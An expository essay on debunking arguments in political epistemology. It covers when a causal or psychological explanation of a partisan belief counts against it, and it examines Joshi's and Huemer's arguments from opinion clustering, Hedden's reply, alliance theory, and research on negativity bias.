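# Debunking arguments against partisan political views: when a psychological explanation of one side's beliefs shows that side to be unreliable

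## How explaining a belief can discredit it

People who disagree about politics often stop discussing the question and start explaining each other's beliefs. Someone who favours more immigration hears a neighbour call for tighter borders and thinks, "They only think that because they are afraid." The neighbour attributes a call for higher taxes on the rich to envy. Both are relying on what philosophers call a debunking argument, an argument that a belief deserves less confidence because of what caused it, made without first showing that the belief is false. Such arguments belong partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and partly to political psychology, which studies where political opinions come from.

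The remark about fear may mean only that the neighbour's opinion is no better a guide to border policy than a coin toss. It may also mean, more strongly, that frightened people get such questions wrong more often than chance, so their support for a policy counts against it. The weaker claim leaves open whether the speaker is any more reliable than the neighbour, since the speaker may have fears too. In conversation, people move from the weaker claim to the stronger one without noticing, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for the other.

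### The steps of the argument

The dismissal has two premises. The first is that fear produced the neighbour's belief that the border should be tighter. The second is that fear is truth-insensitive on questions of border policy, meaning that it would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true. If both premises hold, the neighbour should be less confident, and anyone who had treated the neighbour's opinion as evidence should stop doing so.

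Traldi describes the same structure in *Political Beliefs*, a philosophical introduction to the subject. The argument combines an empirical premise about a belief's origin with an epistemic premise that beliefs with that origin are irrational. Traldi calls the epistemic premise the argument's "cudgel" and notes that nearly every theory of political opinion can supply a cause for use in such an argument. A critic can say, for example, that someone holds a view just because of their personality type or because their group expects it of them.

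The empirical premise needs evidence, but in everyday dismissals it is mostly a guess. The second premise, that the belief's cause is a poor guide to the truth, usually goes unstated, even though its truth varies widely from one subject to the next. Suppose that fear of burglary in a town rises and falls with the number of burglaries. The townspeople's fear then carries information about how much burglary there is, but it may carry none about whether longer prison sentences would reduce it. Pointing out that they are afraid could therefore discredit their belief about sentencing without discrediting their belief about how common burglary is, so the second premise has to specify a domain.

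### Why a causal story is not enough

Every belief has causes, so pointing to one is not enough to discredit a belief. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. A critic who said "you only believe that because you remember his name" would be pointing to evidence that supports White's belief.

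Other causes of a belief don't support it, but they don't discredit it either. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi imagines someone who picks up a history book while waiting in a café for a late friend and learns about the economy of a fourteenth-century city. The friend's lateness has nothing to do with that economy, and the reader would have had no opinion about it if the friend had been on time. But if the book is reliable, the delay merely led the reader to good evidence.

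The political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had trained at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by their meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements true because of how the world is. Those who had trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he seemed to accept the distinction, in some sense, because he had chosen Oxford. John Stuart Mill had made a similar point about religion a century earlier, when he wrote that the causes that make a person an Anglican in London would have made the same person a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. People who vote as their parents did can ask whether they hold their political views for a similar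 reason.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that helped produce the belief but does not bear on its truth. Both the friend's lateness and Cohen's whim fit this definition, so irrelevance alone cannot explain why the two cases differ. Vavova argues that such an influence matters when learning of it gives a person good reason to think they have made a mistake.

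You take part in a study in which you watch a short video and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, a topic you know nothing about. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a dog. The experimenters later write to say that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues favoring a particular reading of the data, and that everyone in that half came to believe what the cues suggested. They cannot tell you which half you were in. It would plainly be a mistake to reason that, because pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been in the other half. The experimenter also believes that pet therapy works, and nobody can prove that the experimenter wasn't primed too. But that is only a bare possibility of error, which exists for every belief, so the experimenter has no need to worry. You have learned that there is about an even chance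 that the cues produced your belief.

Many political dismissals fail because they raise only the possibility of bias. "Your upbringing might have biased you" applies to the speaker as much as to the listener. Evidence that half the people with your upbringing misread the crime figures would give you a reason for doubt, provided that evidence didn't depend on the disputed belief itself. For the same reason, you can't cite the success of pet therapy to show that nobody primed you.

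Some philosophers resist even this. Ronald Dworkin held that if your upbringing inclined you towards the view that the evidence supports, you may count yourself lucky and keep the belief. Vavova replies with a case of hypnosis. Someone who learns that a hypnotist planted their belief that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, just as they ought to if an atlas lists Augusta as the capital. The atlas is evidence about Maine, while the news about the hypnotist is higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. Pilots already apply this distinction. Lack of oxygen at altitude impairs a pilot's judgement while their reasoning still seems sound to them, so, as Joshi points out, a pilot above a certain height does well to trust protocols fixed in advance over judgements made on the spot.

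Dworkin was right, though, that luck alone does not discredit a belief. Traldi quotes an example of White's in which White tosses a coin. If it lands heads, White will kidnap you and force you into a cult whose members believe that President Obama is a disguised alien; otherwise, White will leave you alone. The coin lands tails. Your later political opinions depended on the toss, but that does not discredit them.

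White suspects that what remains of Cohen's worry is about disagreement. On this view, equally able people reject the distinction, and that should trouble Cohen just as much if the dissenters were spread evenly over both universities. Traldi uses a simple example to show that the spread can matter. In one case, all 20,000 students at State expect State to win the big game, and all 5,000 at Tech expect Tech to win. In another, 16,000 students at State and 4,000 at Tech expect State to win, and the rest expect Tech to win. The totals are the same in both cases, with 20,000 students favouring State and 5,000 favouring Tech. But in the second case four-fifths of each student body favours State, including Tech students who have every motive to resist that conclusion, whereas in the first the totals only reflect how many students each university has. Learning what caused a set of opinions can therefore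 change how much weight their number deserves, and knowing only that people disagree doesn't provide that information.

### How strict the second premise should be

It is surprisingly hard to state a principle that discredits only the right beliefs. An obvious candidate is a test philosophers call sensitivity, which discredits any belief the person would still have held if it were false. A child raised in a dogma would have believed it either way, so the test rightly discredits the child's belief. But it also discredits beliefs that nobody would want to give up. Traldi borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which a mother watches her child playing and can see that the child is alive and well. If the child had come to harm, she could not have borne to believe it and would have explained away every sign. Her belief therefore fails the test, even though she knows that her child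 is well.

The way out, I think most readers will feel, lies in asking what did the work.

The mother's wish to believe that her child was healthy could have produced that belief, but she formed it by looking at the child, and looking would not have shown her a healthy child if there had been none. The same holds for a partisan who would have dismissed bad news about a favoured policy. If the news was good, and the partisan believed it after reading it properly, the bias did not produce the belief and does not discredit it. A debunker has to show that the suspect process actually produced the belief.

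A different proposal is that a belief is justified only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why the person holds it. White objects that this would rule out all beliefs about the future, because tomorrow's daylight cannot help cause today's expectation of it. The proposal would then rule out most opinions about policy, since they are predictions of what the policy would do. Traldi concludes that nobody has yet stated a principle of this kind to general satisfaction, but that cases like hypnosis make it even harder to deny that some such principle is correct.

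### The evolutionary version

The best-known debunking arguments in philosophy are about morality. Guy Kahane set out their common scheme in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The causal premise is that some process explains a person's belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off-track", meaning that it does not follow the truth about the subject of the belief. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. In the evolutionary version, the process is natural selection. Parents who put their own children ahead of strangers' children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not morality permits such favouritism. The strength of people's conviction that morality permits it is therefore no sign that they are right.

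Natural selection tracks the truth on some subjects. In Joshi's example, ancestors who thought they could fly by flapping their arms tended to fall off cliffs, so selection favoured accurate beliefs about cliffs. The argument against moral beliefs works only if moral error carried no similar penalty.

Kahane pointed out two problems with arguing this way. First, it presupposes moral truths independent of human attitudes, because otherwise there would be nothing for evolved beliefs to be wrong about. Second, evolution lies behind so much of moral thinking that an argument aimed at one conviction, such as loyalty to kin, also threatens the convictions the debunker started from, such as the badness of suffering. A political debunker faces the second problem whenever all human beings share the cause cited for a belief.

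### Less support, but no disproof

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin. For example, it is a genetic fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because frightened people believe it. The conclusion of a careful debunking argument is only about how much confidence a belief deserves, so it does not involve this mistake. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake biting its own tail. A colleague who knew only of the daydream would have had no reason to accept the ring, since daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry. But benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists now believe in it because of experiments.

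The example also shows how a person can escape a debunking argument. Suppose fear first led the neighbour to the belief about borders, but the neighbour has since read a good deal of research on enforcement. If fear also influenced that reading, the argument still applies. If it did not, the belief now rests on the research, and its origin no longer discredits it. Often fear will have influenced the reading to some degree, and then the neighbour should become somewhat less confident. Joshi accordingly describes evidence that social rewards have shaped a belief as "at least a partial debunker".

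Discrediting a belief in this way does not support the opposing view. If fear fully explains the neighbour's opinion, that opinion is not evidence for or against tighter borders, and how likely they are to be a good policy depends only on the rest of the evidence.

### Reliable, unreliable and anti-reliable

On a set of yes/no questions, a person or group is reliable if it is right more often than chance, unreliable if it is right about as often as chance, and anti-reliable if it is right less often than chance. Suppose a group is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true. A listener who hears the group answer "yes" should multiply the odds on "yes" by *r*/(1 − *r*). If the group answers by flipping a coin, *r* is 1/2, the multiplier is 1, and the odds don't change. If the group is right 30% of the time, the multiplier is 3/7, so a listener who gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 should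 lower it to 0.3.

| How often the group is right | Kind of source | Probability of its answer, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Reliable | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Unreliable | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 30% | Anti-reliable | 0.30 | 0.63 |

When the starting odds are even, a group that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, if the listener knows to reverse its answers. The last column shows that a listener with strong evidence of their own may still agree with an anti-reliable group, but less confidently than before learning the group's view.

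If fear would have led the neighbour to answer "yes" whatever the truth, its multiplier is 1. Showing this kind of insensitivity to the truth can therefore establish at most that the neighbour's opinion is unreliable. To establish that it is anti-reliable, a debunker would instead have to show that fear leads people to answer "yes" more often when the true answer is "no" than when it is "yes". Some philosophers think that anti-reliable sources are rare.

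The definitions apply to yes/no questions, and it is easy to misapply them to others. Someone who guesses which of five measures would cut crime most has a four in five chance of being wrong, and rejecting their choice hardly helps to find the right one. So a person who seems to get everything wrong may only be guessing at questions with many possible answers.

### What changes when only contested questions count

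Political opponents agree about far more than they notice. Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, observes that American liberals and conservatives alike reject slavery, accept interracial marriage and oppose a surprise nuclear attack on Britain. Nobody campaigns on these matters, because they are settled. A camp's record on the questions that remain contested can look very different from its record overall.

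Suppose two people, A and B, answer 100 yes/no questions. A is right 90% of the time and B 70%, and whether A is right on a question doesn't affect B's chance of being right. Multiplying the probabilities gives the expected results.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 63 | 27 |
| **A wrong** | 7 | 3 |

A and B disagree on 34 questions, and A is right on 27 of them and B on 7. So B is reliable about politics overall, being right on 70 questions in 100, but anti-reliable on the questions where the two disagree, being right on only about 21% of them. If B were guessing, they would disagree on 50 questions, and A would be right on 45 of them and B on 5.

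B can score low on the contested questions without having perverse judgement. When two sides give opposite answers to a yes/no question, exactly one is right, so their scores on these questions must add up to 100%. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, concludes that if one political camp is reliable on the contested questions, the other must be anti-reliable on them. Hedden objects to the implication that the losing side would then be drawn towards falsehood in general, since it may have reached its wrong answers by bad luck and be right about nearly everything else. The table supports Hedden on that point. It also shows that being anti-reliable need not imply much about a person's judgement. If A is right 90% of the time and B 89%, B is still right on less than half of the contested questions, about 47%.

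Even though B is usually wrong when the two disagree, B's opinion is still evidence for what B believes. Suppose a listener starts from even odds and hears A answer "no", which lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.1. If B then answers "yes", the probability rises to about 0.21, because B is 70% reliable, but A's answer still outweighs B's. If B were guessing, the probability would stay at 0.1. B scores poorly on contested questions because A, who is better informed, is on the other side of every one. Reversing B's answers to these questions therefore means adopting A's, and a listener can do that only with some reason to think A is the more accurate of the two.

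The calculation concerns two individuals whose errors are independent, whereas political camps have millions of members who make many of the same choices. If ten people each independently have a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all ten miss a given question is about six in a million. Joshi gives the example of a hard physics quiz, where physicists' answers cluster around the truth and laypeople's answers scatter. A difference in accuracy can therefore explain why B is wrong in most disagreements with A, but not why a whole camp would be wrong on the same questions.

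A psychological explanation can show that one side is unreliable only if that side's errors have a common source. Joshi gives the example of an engineer who plans a moon landing using 2.62 metres per second squared for lunar gravity instead of 1.62. Every trajectory that depends on the figure will be wrong, as will those of any colleague who copies it. A shared fear or a trusted newspaper might similarly cause errors in politics, but only on the questions it influences.

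## Two opposed clusters of unrelated opinions

The questions that divide political camps appear to have little to do with one another, so a single error is unlikely to affect people's answers to all of them. Yet Americans who support gun control are much more likely than other Americans to support welfare programmes and abortion rights. Some philosophers think this pattern is enough to cast doubt on both camps, even without a psychological explanation such as fear or envy.

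Their argument concerns orthogonal issues. Two issues are orthogonal if, on the direct evidence, an answer to one gives no reason for any particular answer to the other. The argument also requires clusters, which are sets of answers to many issues that far more people hold together than chance would predict. Hedden notes that people with mixed opinions may still outnumber the members of the two clusters, so long as no particular mixture is as common as the two party lines.

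### Why two clusters look worse than one

In *Why people are irrational about politics*, Huemer argues that political disagreement is so widespread, strong and persistent because most people are irrational about politics. One of his reasons is that people's opinions on unrelated issues cluster. If people formed each opinion by weighing the evidence on that issue, he argues, these opinions would not correlate at all.

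Some opinions that seem to support each other are negatively correlated. Fetuses and many animals are sentient but not intelligent, so anyone who thinks that animals have rights has some reason to think that fetuses do too. Huemer would therefore expect opponents of abortion to be more likely than other people to support animal rights, but he observes that they are less likely. Someone who supports both animal rights and abortion rights can reply that a pregnant woman has a claim over her own body, and that meat-eaters have no comparable claim over a cow. This reply weakens the link between the two issues, but it doesn't explain why the correlation is negative.

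Huemer considers an innocent explanation of clustering, that some people are good at getting to the truth. If affirmative action is just and abortion is permissible, such people will tend to believe both, although neither claim supports the other. But this explains only one cluster, because people with poor judgement should get some questions right and others wrong in no pattern. Huemer finds it implausible that many people are "in general drawn toward falsity". Since there are two opposed clusters, Huemer concludes that probably neither is the true one.

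Joshi directs a similar argument at individual partisans. It starts from nine claims that divide Americans, about abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. It then runs as follows.

1. These issues are orthogonal.
2. Opinion on them nevertheless forms two clusters, which give opposite answers.
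3. A partisan who is justified in taking the party line throughout must suppose that their own side is reliable on these issues.
4. The partisan must then also suppose that the other side is anti-reliable on them.
5. No psychologically realistic way of forming beliefs would lead a large group to the wrong answer on so many unrelated subjects.
6. So the partisan should become less confident.

In Joshi's physics quiz, the physicists can ignore the laypeople's disagreement because the laypeople's answers are scattered, with no second cluster of people who get everything wrong.

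Mistakes do correlate when they follow from the same false premise, as with the engineer who uses the wrong figure for lunar gravity. Joshi's political equivalent is Bob, a libertarian who thinks that the state may tax people only to pay for police, courts and a few other public goods. If Bob's principle is false, he will be wrong about public spending on healthcare, unemployment insurance and subsidised housing. But those questions are not orthogonal, since Bob answers them all from a single principle. Joshi cannot find a mistake that would also make Bob wrong about policing and carbon taxes.

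Low intelligence wouldn't explain why one side is wrong across unrelated issues, because it should produce guesses rather than consistent errors. It also doesn't divide the two sides neatly, since Joshi cites research linking greater cognitive ability to more liberal views on social issues and more conservative views on economic ones. Joshi considers sensitivity to threat, distrust of experts and differences in moral foundations as other explanations, and thinks moral foundations the most promising. One side might also just have been unlucky, or have several biases at once. Joshi thinks it more likely that each side is right about some things, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

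The less reliable a partisan thinks the other side is, the more the argument should make them doubt their own views. Someone who thinks the other side is right on 45% of the contested questions has very little unreliability to explain. The argument is strongest against a person who holds every one of a party's positions with great confidence, and it doesn't apply to someone with five liberal opinions and four conservative ones. The person with mixed opinions need not be any more rational. Joshi imagines Bill, who arrives at such a mixture by reading tea leaves. The argument also doesn't apply to libertarians and Marxists if they derive their opinions from one principle, although they may have adopted that principle for bad reasons.

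### How closely opinions go together

Joshi relies on a 2018 survey in which Simon Cullen asked 406 people how far they agreed with the nine claims. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Cullen asked about political identification near the end to avoid priming the other answers. Political identification correlated with each of those answers, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.58 in absolute value.

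The correlations between issues were mostly lower. Believing that illegal immigration is a serious problem correlated with opposing gun control at 0.385, and wanting a higher minimum wage correlated with believing that the police unfairly target African Americans at 0.441. Joshi compares these figures with the correlation between height and weight among male students, which is about 0.4. If two yes/no questions each split people evenly, a correlation of 0.4 would let you correctly predict one answer from the other 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

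Principal component analysis looks for combinations of answers, called components, that account for as much as possible of the variation between people. In the survey, it found one component, which amounts to a left-right scale and explained 44.2% of the variation. If the nine answers had been unrelated, each component would have explained only about 11%, so the clustering is strong. But the scale leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so plenty of people could still hold several of the other side's opinions.

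A paid online sample of 406 people is weak evidence, but larger surveys support the same conclusion. The Pew Research Center found that Americans' opinions became much more consistent along ideological lines between 1994 and 2014. Answers from the 8,280 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey also fit a network with two conflicting partisan belief systems.

Opinions cluster more in some people than in others. *The structure of mass political belief systems* (Bentall, Zavlis and Hyland, 2025) revisits the political scientist Philip Converse's prediction that opinions would be highly correlated among people with strong ideological commitments and less so among others. Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, whose work Joshi discusses, found that Americans' opinions on race and economics go together but have much less to do with their opinions on religious matters such as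 abortion. The exception was non-Hispanic whites in the top fifth for "human capital" (roughly, education and skills), whose opinions on all these matters fit a single left-right scale fairly well. *To Understand American Politics, You Need To Move Beyond Left And Right* (Brooklyn Eagle, 2023) reports that many Americans have strong views that fit neither side.

The argument therefore applies to fewer people than talk of polarisation suggests, although they probably include many of those who argue about politics most. Joshi thinks that replacing the single scale with two dimensions wouldn't exempt them, because immigration, wages and affirmative action all belong to the racial and economic dimension and still seem to be orthogonal.

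### Whether a principle connects the issues

If all the issues depended on one principle, a single mistake about it could make one side wrong on every issue. Two opposed clusters of opinions would then be no more surprising than Bob's errors about public spending.

Liberals might say that their opinions come from concern for the worst off. The philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View holds that benefiting people matters more, morally, the worse off they are. Joshi replies that somebody could accept this view and still hold the conservative position on wages, affirmative action and immigration. They might think that a higher minimum wage prices unskilled workers out of jobs, that admissions preferences harm the students they aim to help, and that the United States should give its limited immigration places to people from Ethiopia before people from Mexico, a much richer country. Researchers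 dispute the claims about wages and admissions, and settling one dispute would not settle the other.

This shows that the Priority View doesn't entail the liberal answers, but it may still support them. Joshi counts issues as orthogonal if a position on one "doesn't commit you" to a position on another, and Hedden objects that this test is too lenient. Supporting public healthcare doesn't commit anyone to supporting public education, but the two are plainly related. Similarly, somebody who gives priority to the worst off and has no firm view about the economics may have some reason to lean towards a higher minimum wage and towards admitting poor immigrants. Several weak links like this could account for part of a correlation of 0.4, but they could hardly justify great confidence in all nine of a party's positions.

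Small government, the principle people usually credit to conservatives, fits poorly with some of their views. Joshi points out that conservatives seem to want more spending on border security, and Hedden adds that a ban on abortion is a large intrusion by the state into private life. The idea that liberals stand up for the little guy is also hard to apply to abortion, since conservatives would say that they are the ones standing up for the most vulnerable, the fetus. Neither principle has much to do with whether climate change is a serious problem.

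Religion connects some of these opinions better. Joshi accepts that a particular interpretation of Abrahamic religion may link opposition to abortion with opposition to same-sex marriage. A secular liberal could then say that conservatives are wrong about both issues because they apply that interpretation, and a religious conservative could say that liberals are wrong about both because they reject it. Either explanation removes two of the nine issues from the argument, leaving seven.

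Partisans could look for further principles to cover the remaining seven issues. But if it took five principles to cover all nine, they would have to explain why the other side is wrong about all five, which Joshi says "kicks the problem up one level". Finding such principles would still help somewhat, because fewer independent errors would need explaining. If one principle covered all nine issues, the special problem about clusters would disappear, leaving only general worries about disagreement and irrelevant influences.

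In *A Conflict of Visions*, the economist Thomas Sowell proposed something close to a single principle behind the clusters. Econlib's *Holcombe, Sowell, and Tim Urban's Ladder* explains that he traced them to a "constrained" and an "unconstrained" vision. Roughly, the constrained vision takes human nature to be fixed and flawed, and the unconstrained vision takes it to be improvable. That one difference could affect what people expect of prisons, welfare payments and peace treaties. It does less to explain why a camp would change its mind about trade within a few years.

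### Tribes and alliances

The brothers Hyrum and Verlan Lewis think no principle unites either side. In *Our Big Fight Over Nothing*, Hyrum Lewis (2020) describes an "essentialist" theory, in which people start from a principle, derive their opinions from it and join the side that agrees with them. He prefers a "social" theory, in which people first join a side because of their family, their peers or one issue they care about, then adopt its other positions, and only afterwards think of a principle to connect them.

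As evidence, Lewis says that within about a decade self-described conservatives went from hostility to Russia to a friendlier view, and from strong support for free trade to strong opposition. If the same people reversed their opinion of trade because their party had, that would clearly indicate a truth-insensitive process, since the effects of trade did not reverse at the same time. Polls of self-described conservatives are weaker evidence, because some people may have adopted the label and others dropped it. Lewis's examples of reversals come from the right, though the theory is about both sides.

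The brothers' claim allows for exceptions. Verlan Lewis, discussing *The Myth of Left and Right*, the book they wrote together, grants that some people connect their political opinions through a belief system such as Aristotelianism, Christianity or libertarianism. When the economist Bryan Caplan told them in an interview posted by the University of Texas that the social theory was 85% true, they maintained that it was 100% true. But a later exchange on the book makes clear that they don't think everyone is entirely tribal, only that 85% conformity is enough to explain the clusters. The other 15% matters to a debunker because some of them may have reasoned their way to their cluster's positions, and their neighbours' conformity doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

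Conformity explains why members of a side agree with each other, but not how the side got its positions. Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2024) argue in *Strange Bedfellows* that political belief systems come from alliances, which differ between countries and change over time. In their account, people support some ethnic, religious, economic and occupational groups against others, and use whatever moral principles help their allies at the moment.

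Pinsof and colleagues find the resulting inconsistencies on both sides. American conservatives say they want more respect for authority, but think business owners should disobey regulations they consider unfair. Liberals object to the millions that chief executives earn but not to the millions that film stars earn, and they support labour unions but not police unions. Pinsof and colleagues say that no moral thread connects such beliefs. Each side could argue that some of these pairs are consistent. For example, someone might oppose police unions because they protect armed officers from discipline, a concern that doesn't apply to a bakers' union. Poll results for a whole camp also don't show that the same individuals hold both opinions in a pair.

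Even so, alliance theory offers an explanation of the second cluster, which Huemer found hard to explain. When a coalition takes up a group's cause, its rivals have a motive to take the other side, even if the issue is unrelated to earlier ones. After this has happened many times, the two coalitions will give opposite answers to many unrelated questions, even if nobody is drawn towards falsehood.

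A partisan might reply that only the other side came together in this way. Joshi considers a version in which powerful interests manipulate voters by bundling unrelated false positions. But both sides need a broad coalition in a two-party system, so the suspicion applies equally to both. Joshi compares partisans who respond by repeating the arguments for their own positions to a father who says that his two-year-old is the cutest in the world and tells doubters to just look at him.

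Pinsof had earlier used American election survey data to test alliance theory against theories that explain opinions by how much people value equality, and the results favoured alliances on every policy examined. In *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, Brandt and Cassario doubt that values can be left out altogether. They studied what predicts whether Republicans or Democrats dislike a group more, using 16 groups from the 2016 election survey, including Muslims, feminists, the police and rich people. They measured a group's values by its perceived conservatism, and its alliance by the share of its vote that went to Donald Trump.

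Perceived conservatism and voting each predicted the partisan difference in hostility to groups very well, with correlations above 0.8 in absolute value, and both still predicted it when Brandt and Cassario put them into one model. Muslims fit alliance theory particularly well, because Americans see them as rather conservative, but they mostly vote Democratic, and Republicans dislike them more than Democrats do. However, the study covered only sixteen groups, and its data can't show whether values produce alliances or alliances produce professed values. It also didn't measure opinions on policy.

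If alliances fully explain why the opinions cluster, both camps got their opinions on contested questions from a process that would have produced them whatever the truth was, so both are unreliable on those questions. If values explain part of the clustering, the clustering can't rule out that one camp has better values than the other.

### Hedden's model

Hedden argues that belonging to a cluster can be evidence for a person's reliability rather than against it. The argument uses an imaginary large population and a list of orthogonal yes/no questions. Some people think for themselves. They all have the same, somewhat better than even chance of getting any given question right, regardless of how other people answer or how they did on other questions. Everyone else picks one of a few opinion leaders and copies all of that leader's answers. The leaders are a random selection of the independent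 thinkers.

Suppose an independent thinker has a 60% chance of getting each of ten questions right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 60 in 10,000. The chance of giving any particular set of answers with exactly one mistake is 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 40 in 10,000.

| Questions right | People giving each particular set of answers, per 10,000 | Number of such sets | Total people, per 10,000 |
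|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 9 | 40 | 10 | 403 |
| 8 | 27 | 45 | 1,209 |
| 6 | 12 | 210 | 2,508 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Far more people get exactly six questions right than get all ten right, but they are spread across 210 different sets of answers, with only about 12 people sharing each set. The fully correct set is the most common one. Independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, even though hardly any of them are right about everything.

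In the model, any cluster that does not surround the truth must come from copying. So if there are two clusters, one surrounds the truth and the other consists of followers. People who learn only that they are at the centre of one of two clusters should raise their estimate of the probability that they are right about everything from 0.006 to about 0.5. The Lewis brothers infer from the lack of a unifying principle that neither party has a monopoly on truth. Hedden answers that orthogonality makes it unlikely that a given individual is right about everything, but does not make this unlikely for a given cluster.

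In the model, a cluster member's confidence should rise from 0.6 to nearly 1 on questions where the two clusters agree. But Hedden concedes that it should fall to about 0.5 where they disagree, unless the member has evidence that favours one cluster over the other.

Learning about the clusters makes each contested answer less probable but the whole set more probable, because it makes the answers depend on one another. Suppose the clusters disagree on all ten questions. Before learning about them, you could expect to have six answers right and had almost no chance of having all ten right. Afterwards, you have an even chance of having all ten right or none, so you expect five right on average. This dependence is also why Hedden defines orthogonality in terms of direct evidence only. Facts about who believes what can make an opinion on abortion evidence for an opinion on guns, although nothing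 about abortion itself does so.

Hedden thinks that partisans may well have evidence that favours one cluster. Studies of how a minimum wage affects employment, for example, are still as good evidence as they ever were. People can also ask themselves how they formed their opinions. In a world with two clusters, someone who realises that they copied a leader should become nearly certain that the other side is right. But people seem to be bad at recognising how they formed their opinions. Joshi quotes the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, whose participants followed their party's stated position on a policy almost regardless of the policy's content. They denied doing this, but believed that their opponents would do it.

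The shape of a cluster could also help show whether its members think independently or copy a leader. Independent thinkers make scattered mistakes, so many of them should differ from the most popular set of answers on only a few questions. Followers who copy all of a leader's answers should produce few such small differences. Hedden admits that this contrast disappears if followers sometimes depart from their leader, as real ones surely do.

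Joshi's practical advice fits Hedden's concession quite well. Besides lowering one's confidence, Joshi recommends seeking out the evidence that people on the other side usually have. It would be silly to just pick four or five opinions and switch them to the other side's. The members of each camp may have responded reasonably to the evidence they encountered, but they may have encountered only half of the evidence.

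### The size of real parties

In the worked example, only 60 of 10,000 independent thinkers answer every question correctly, and only 463 get at least nine right. If 1,000 other people copied a single leader's answers, their cluster would stand out more. Hedden accepts that the cluster around the truth may not be large or prominent, and he doesn't claim that either American party is right about everything.

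The model's figure of 0.5 assumes that there are two clusters and that one of them surrounds the truth. If both large clusters consist of followers and the truth lies in an unknown third, then belonging to a large cluster gives someone little reason to think they are right about everything. Both parties have also changed their positions over time, which is a further reason for suspicion that Hedden credits to Daniel Greco.

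For one in ten independent thinkers to get all ten questions right, each would need about a 79% chance of being right on any given question, which may be possible. Some people may also be more competent than others, and about 350 of 1,000 well-informed people would get a perfect score if each were right 90% of the time. But a partisan who appeals to these possibilities is claiming that members of one party are unusually good judges of contested questions, which the other party denies.

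The assumption of independence is also doubtful. People who think for themselves still read the same newspapers, and many of them may be misled by the same statistic. Hedden grants that the model is unrealistic in many respects, and says that the main conclusion needs only a good number of independent-minded people who do better than chance on every question. Even that is a strong assumption, because if the evidence that is easiest to find on some question is misleading, independent thinkers will tend to get that question wrong, and their cluster will not form around the truth.

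The model does show that two opposed clusters of opinion don't prove that both sides are irrational. Even the followers in it are as accurate on average as they would have been on their own, since their leader is just as likely to be right.

### Whether a group can be reliably wrong

Piovarchy, in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, gives a more general reason to doubt that any group is anti-reliable. The paper is about people who discover that they share a belief with a group they think badly of. For example, Cory believes that refugees commit more crime than other people, and is upset to learn that white nationalists think so too. Piovarchy thinks people in Cory's position should usually ignore such a discovery, because groups that do worse than chance are very rare.

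People who are reliably wrong seem common because people who know very little get nearly every open-ended question wrong. On true/false questions, the same people would score about 50%, because guessing every answer wrong is as hard as guessing every answer right, as with coin tosses. To do much worse, they would have to respond to the evidence systematically but backwards.

Piovarchy argues that apparent counterexamples usually depend on somebody who is reliable. Charles, a security guard at a university, thinks that scientists belong to a global conspiracy and believes the opposite of whatever they say in their talks. You could learn a lot by reversing Charles's opinions, but only because the scientists are reliable. In another case, a left-leaning Australian who knows little about the candidates for the US Supreme Court treats Donald Trump's choice as evidence that the candidate is a poor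 one. This may be sensible, but it doesn't mean that Trump is bad at judging candidates, since he may be choosing accurately by values that the Australian rejects.

The wording of a question can also determine whether a group gets it right. Suppose that refugees commit somewhat less crime than other people. If white nationalists are asked whether refugees commit more crime, they will say yes and be wrong. If they are asked whether refugees commit the same amount, they will say no and be right. To be wrong both times, they would have to believe, incoherently, that refugees commit both more crime than other people and the same amount.

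A survey writer could likewise make either of two opposed political camps look anti-reliable by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose that raising the minimum wage would eliminate 100,000 jobs, and that opponents of the increase predict a loss of 500,000 while supporters predict none. Only the supporters would be right about whether the loss would exceed 300,000, and only the opponents would be right about whether any jobs would be lost.

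Piovarchy's point about rarity gives good reason to think that few people have a general tendency to get things wrong, but it is harder to apply to contested questions. The less accurate of two people is usually wrong on the yes/no questions where they disagree, even without such a tendency. In Hedden's model, for example, if a leader gets six out of ten questions right, the leader's followers are reliable overall but wrong on all four questions where they disagree with the people at the centre of the true cluster.

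Joshi's argument therefore depends on too strong a requirement, that partisans have a psychological explanation of systematic error on the other side. They need only claim that the other side is somewhat less accurate and that something makes its members' errors coincide. A shared leader or an alliance would be enough, and both are common. But the other side can explain its opponents' views in the same way, and the existence of two clusters doesn't show which side is more accurate.

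## Sensitivity to threat as an explanation of conservative views

People in a political camp might make the same errors because they share a temperament, just as they might because they share a leader or an alliance. In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Differences in negativity bias underlie variations in political ideology*, the political scientists Hibbing, Smith and Alford (2014) argue that conservatives react more strongly than liberals to unpleasant things and pay more attention to them. On this account, conservatives have a stronger negativity bias, which is the general human tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones.

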